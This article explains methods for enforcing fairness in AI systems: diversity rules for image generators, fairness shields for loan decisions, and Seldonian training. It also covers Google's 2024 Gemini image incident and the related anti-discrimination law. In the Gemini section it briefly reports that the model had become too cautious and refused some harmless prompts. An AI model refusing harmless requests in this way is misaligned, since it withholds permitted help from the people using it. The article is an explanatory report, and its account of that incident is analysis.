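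The rule needs two *grouping functions*, which are programs that sort images. One sorts by subject, for example into "poor person", "not a poor person" and "unrelated". The other sorts by group, for example into "woman", "man" and "cannot tell". The method ignores images that are unrelated to the subject or whose group is unclear, such as a picture of someone seen from behind, and applies the rule to the rest.

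Cheng and colleagues define three versions of the rule. Each group must appear at least once, or must keep reappearing forever, or must reappear within a fixed number $\beta$ of relevant images. In temporal logic, the last version is:

$$\Box\Diamond_{\le\beta}\,(\text{the image shows group }k)\quad\text{for every group }k$$

Only this version is a safety property, because after $\beta$ relevant images in a row without a woman, no later image can repair the violation. Under the other two versions, a group that is missing from the first million images could still appear later, so no finite record can prove a violation.

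### How large a gap the rule allows

Suppose there are $G$ groups with the same $\beta$. Each group appears at least once in any $\beta$ consecutive relevant images, so its long-run share is at least $1/\beta$. The most common group can have only what the other $G-1$ groups leave, which is at most $1-(G-1)/\beta$. The difference between the largest and smallest shares is therefore limited to:

$$f_{\max}-f_{\min}\le\left(1-\frac{G-1}{\beta}\right)-\frac1\beta=1-\frac G\beta$$

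(Cheng and colleagues state the same limit, although the last line of their proof subtracts the wrong term.) For two groups, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Largest difference in shares | Most uneven sequence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a man and a woman in strict alternation |
| 3 | 0.33 | two men, then one woman |
| 4 | 0.5 | three men, then one woman |
| 10 | 0.8 | nine men, then one woman |

A user who wants the shares to differ by at most 0.1 must choose $\beta=2$, which removes all randomness. The rule is also a poor test of whether a generator is balanced, because it prevents long absences but does little to equalise shares. A generator that chose men and women with equal probability would break the rule for $\beta=10$ after about 1,000 images on average, because ten of the same sex in a row eventually happen by chance. A generator that showed exactly one woman in every ten images,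 at regular intervals, would never break it.

### Counters and an added instruction

To enforce the rule, a program keeps a counter for each group that records how many relevant images remain before the group's deadline. It works as follows:

1. Set every counter to $\beta$.
2. When a prompt arrives, check whether it concerns the subject and leaves the group open. If not, generate the image as requested and leave the counters alone.
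3. If $k$ groups all have a counter of $k$, choose one of them at random and add an instruction to the prompt to show that group.
4. Release the image and classify it. Reset the counter of the group it shows to $\beta$, and subtract one from the others.

The third step looks ahead because when three groups are all due within three images, each of those images must show a different one of them. Cheng and colleagues give an example with four ethnic groups and $\beta=50$. The generator produces 47 Asian business leaders in a row, which brings the other three counters down to 3. The program then adds an instruction to each of the next three prompts, and the images show a Caucasian, a Latino and an African American leader. The sequence obeys the rule even though 94% of the leaders come from one group and 2% from each of the others.

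A prompt that names a group, such as "a young lady", passes through unchanged and does not affect the counters. This respects the user's request, but the program therefore enforces the rule only on images from neutral prompts. If a hundred users in a row ask for male business leaders, the full sequence breaks the rule and the program does not correct it.

Treating all users as one audience also means that if ten users take turns and $\beta=10$, one of them could receive every picture of a woman while the other nine see only men.

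### Tests on two image generators

Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT with OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3, and GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They collected sequences of at least 40 images from neutral prompts. For "successful business leader", the smallest $\beta$ that each sequence satisfied for gender was close to 5. These sequences were at least as regular as chance, since the longest run of identical results in forty tosses of a fair coin averages between five and six. For "poor person", women appeared much less often, and the smallest $\beta$ was between 13 and 20.

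Ethnicity followed a similar pattern. Every ethnic group kept reappearing in sequences of business leaders, but some sequences of poor or overweight people left out at least one group entirely. Almost all the overweight people GLM-4 generated were white. These results support the decision to set a separate rule for each subject.

They also looked at combinations of attributes. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical (ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024), so they required only that every *pair* of values appear together at least once. They prompted GLM-4 to generate sequences of up to 80 images of a "successful person", making each image different from earlier ones, and tracked ethnicity, gender, occupation and whether the person was fuller-figured. No sequence reached 40% coverage of the pairs, and all but one largely stopped adding new pairs after about 25 images.

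There is much less evidence for enforcement. Cheng and colleagues show one sequence of overweight people that GLM-4 generated with the added instructions. It looks far more varied than the sequence without them. They do not report how often the generator followed an instruction or how many deadlines it missed.

### When the generator or the classifier is wrong

The correctness argument assumes that the generator always follows the added instruction and that the check on the prompt is always right. Token blocking can prevent the generator from outputting a forbidden token, but the generator may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

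If the generator fails to follow one instruction, the program can permanently stop correcting the imbalance. Suppose the generator never shows women unless told to. When the women's counter reaches 1, the program adds the instruction. If the generator shows a man anyway, the counter drops to 0. The published algorithm adds an instruction only when a counter equals 1 or more, so it will never add the instruction to show a woman again. Developers can fix this easily by making the program act on any overdue counter. They could also classify each image before releasing it and retry if it shows the wrong group. If the generator follows the instruction 90% of the time, independently on each try, three tries would reduce the failure rate to 0.1%.

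Errors in the image classifier are harder to fix. If it mistakes a man for a woman, the program resets the women's counter and postpones the next image that actually shows a woman. With $\beta=10$ and a 5% error rate, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine consecutive men causes such a reset. The program's log would still show every deadline as met, because it uses the same classifier. The guarantee therefore covers only the classifier's labels, and someone has to check a sample of images by hand to find out how well those labels match what users see.

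### Shields that change decisions

A *fairness shield* is a separate program that makes the final decision, so it can enforce fairness whatever the model recommends. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) place the shield after a decision-maker such as a loan model. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it. It then keeps or reverses the recommendation so that the groups' approval rates differ by no more than a set limit after a fixed number of applicants.

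Suppose the lender limits the gap between two groups' approval rates to 15 percentage points over 20 applicants. After 19, the model and shield have approved six of ten people from group A and four of nine from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the model recommends declining. That would leave approval rates of 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, so the shield has to approve the application, and the rates become 60% and 50%.

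The shield plans ahead to avoid expensive reversals. It works backwards from the last applicant, giving every fair final result a cost of zero and every unfair one an infinite cost. For earlier points, the expected future cost is:

$$v=\sum_x\theta(x)\,\min\{v_{\text{keep}},\;v_{\text{change}}+c\}$$

Here $x$ is a possible next applicant together with the model's recommendation, $\theta(x)$ is its probability and $c$ is the cost of changing the recommendation. The shield never enters a position from which some series of applicants would force an unfair result, because such positions also have infinite cost. For approval rates, the shield needs to store only four numbers, the counts of applicants and approvals in each group, so computing a shield for 100 applicants took about one second.

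The guarantee covers every possible run, not just the average. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that it still holds if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as they are positive for exactly the cases that can occur. Wrong estimates only make the shield reverse more decisions than necessary, or ones that are worse to reverse.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on standard datasets about income, credit, criminal justice and bank marketing. Without a shield, the models exceeded the fairness limit in 44% of cases for equal approval rates and in 65% for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among qualified people. With a shield, they never exceeded it. Equal opportunity is harder to enforce outside a simulation because the shield later needs data on whether each person was qualified, including those who were declined.

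Starting a new shield every month does not keep the total fair. Suppose that in January a lender receives 40 applications from group A and 10 from group B, and approves 80% of each group. In February it receives 10 from A and 40 from B, and approves 20% of each. The approval rates are equal within each month, but over the two months the lender has approved 68% of group A and 32% of group B.

A *dynamic* shield recomputes its plan each period from the whole record. It was fair in all simulated runs of ten periods, although when the fairness measure was equal opportunity, the conditions of the proof held in only about half of the runs.

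In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) criticise the earlier shields for switching abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. Their shield reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes less fair. With one of their settings, the probability is $4(\mu-0.5)^2$, where $\mu$ is one company's share of advertising slots and the target is one half. At a share of 0.6, the shield reverses 4% of further decisions that favour that company, and at 0.8 it reverses 36%.

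This gives up certainty, but after an initial period the share stays within a wide range with high probability, and in the long run it settles within a narrower one. Across 18 combinations of dataset and model, the new shield's final gap in approval rates averaged 2.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the dynamic shield. But it reversed about 25 decisions in every 500, compared with about six for the dynamic shield. The dynamic shield's average gap was already well inside the 15-point limit, so the extra reversals are worthwhile only if the lender values a smaller gap than the limit requires.

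None of these experiments used a language model. A shield could be added to a language model that writes decision letters beginning with "approved" or "declined", but if the shield changed the decision, it would also have to rewrite the rest of the letter. Otherwise an applicant might receive an approval followed by reasons for refusal.

### Training that may return no model

*Seldonian* training tests a model for fairness before anyone uses it. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues describe a training algorithm that splits its data in two. It trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other to test whether the candidate meets the user's constraint. If the test gives enough confidence that it does, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

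Let $g$ measure how far a model exceeds the permitted unfairness, so that a value of zero or less is acceptable. For the lender, $g$ could be the difference in approval rates minus 0.15. If $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, the guarantee is:

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

"No Solution Found" is an acceptable output. Suppose the candidate model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B in the held-out data. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the upper confidence limit on the gap is about 14 percentage points, and the model passes. With 200 from each, the limit is about 20 points, so the algorithm returns no model, even though the measured gap is the same.

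With $\delta=0.05$, the probability that the algorithm returns an unfair model is at most 5%, but more than 5% of the models it returns may be unfair. For example, if a hundred lenders train on data that yields only unfair models, about five of those models could still pass, and every model returned would be unfair. The guarantee also no longer holds if a lender keeps retraining against the same held-out data until a model passes.

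The main experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the gap in average error was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions kept the gap within the requested 0.05. The statistical test behind this result relies on an approximation, so Thomas and colleagues describe the confidence level as approximately 95%.

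Seldonian algorithms were also used to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, and were the only ones that reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness tested. Two existing fairness methods each failed on at least one. The Seldonian approach is not limited to fairness. In a simulated treatment for diabetes, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses without increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar in any of 200 trials.

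Enforcing fairness takes more data and sometimes reduces accuracy. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives an invented house-price example in which the algorithm needed about 1,000 records before it could return a model. That model was less accurate than ordinary regression, but it met the requirement that accuracy be similar in two postal areas, which the ordinary model always failed.

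*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) extends the method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its constraint limits the average harmfulness of replies, as scored by another trained model, and does not compare groups. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% limit. But the trials reused data by resampling, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

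The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in training. A shield does not need this assumption as long as it can still identify the groups, because it responds to the model's actual decisions. It can also correct a model bought from another company, whereas a Seldonian algorithm certifies only a model that it returns, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out.

### Google's pictures of people

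All of these methods enforce whatever rule someone gives them, even where the rule is inappropriate. Google's Gemini chatbot is a well-known example of misplaced pressure for diversity. In February 2024, users found that it depicted some historical figures inaccurately. For example, it showed Black and Asian people in uniform when asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

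Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, he said, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He did not describe the tuning in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembled the added instructions of Cheng and colleagues.

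Their method could make the same mistake. "A German soldier in 1943" names no ethnicity, so a simple check would treat the prompt as neutral and let the program add an instruction. The counters would work correctly even if the check misclassified the prompt. Cheng and colleagues define a neutral prompt by what it implies about the image, not by the words it contains. That definition would exclude this case if the language model that does the checking has enough historical information.

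In August 2024, Google began letting users generate images of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users in English. It said it had improved the product's technology, evaluation sets and adversarial testing. It did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depiction of minors. The announcement gave no error rates for historical prompts or for diversity on ordinary ones, so it did not show whether Google had solved both problems or traded one for the other.

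The case also influenced US policy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cited a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that put historical accuracy first and do not favour an ideology. A supplier to the US government would therefore have to show that any diversity rule does not change responses to factual requests.

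### When the correction is itself discrimination

Unlike an inaccurate picture, which misinforms people, a reversed loan decision costs someone money. In the example of the 20 applicants, the shield approved the last one because that person was in group B and at the end of the queue. It could have declined the same application from someone in group A at that position. A shield can also meet its limit by declining people from group A whom the model would have approved. Chief Justice John Roberts stated the general objection, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it," in the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions.

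The usual reply is that the model's original decisions are not a neutral starting point. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that US employment law also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". In the Brazilian data, for example, the standard methods underestimated women's grades, so correcting them made the average prediction for women more accurate and took nothing from men that their grades had earned. The reply is weaker for a shield, because its only inputs are the group, the recommendation and a cost, which are not enough to determine whether a particular applicant was treated unfairly.

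US employment law makes a similar distinction. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court said that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination to do this, but that employers may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while they are still designing a test. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) confirmed that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue.

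A shield that reverses hiring decisions according to applicants' race looks very much like the adjustment that Title VII forbids. Seldonian training is easier to defend as a design choice if the developer uses applicants' group membership only to test for fairness and the finished model does not receive it. That defence is an inference from *Ricci*, which did not concern machine learning. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex.

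EU law allows more positive action, but not automatic preference. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers had to assess each candidate individually and could choose the man if reasons specific to him justified it. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps developers who need group labels for a fairness test, but it does not authorize a program to reverse a decision because of those labels.

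*Kalanke* and *Marschall* both concerned jobs, so they do not settle what a lender may do. In hiring, a company could bring a shield closer to the rule in *Marschall* by letting a person overrule any of its reversals after looking at the individual case. The shield could then no longer guarantee the approval rates, because the proof assumes that the shield's decisions are final.
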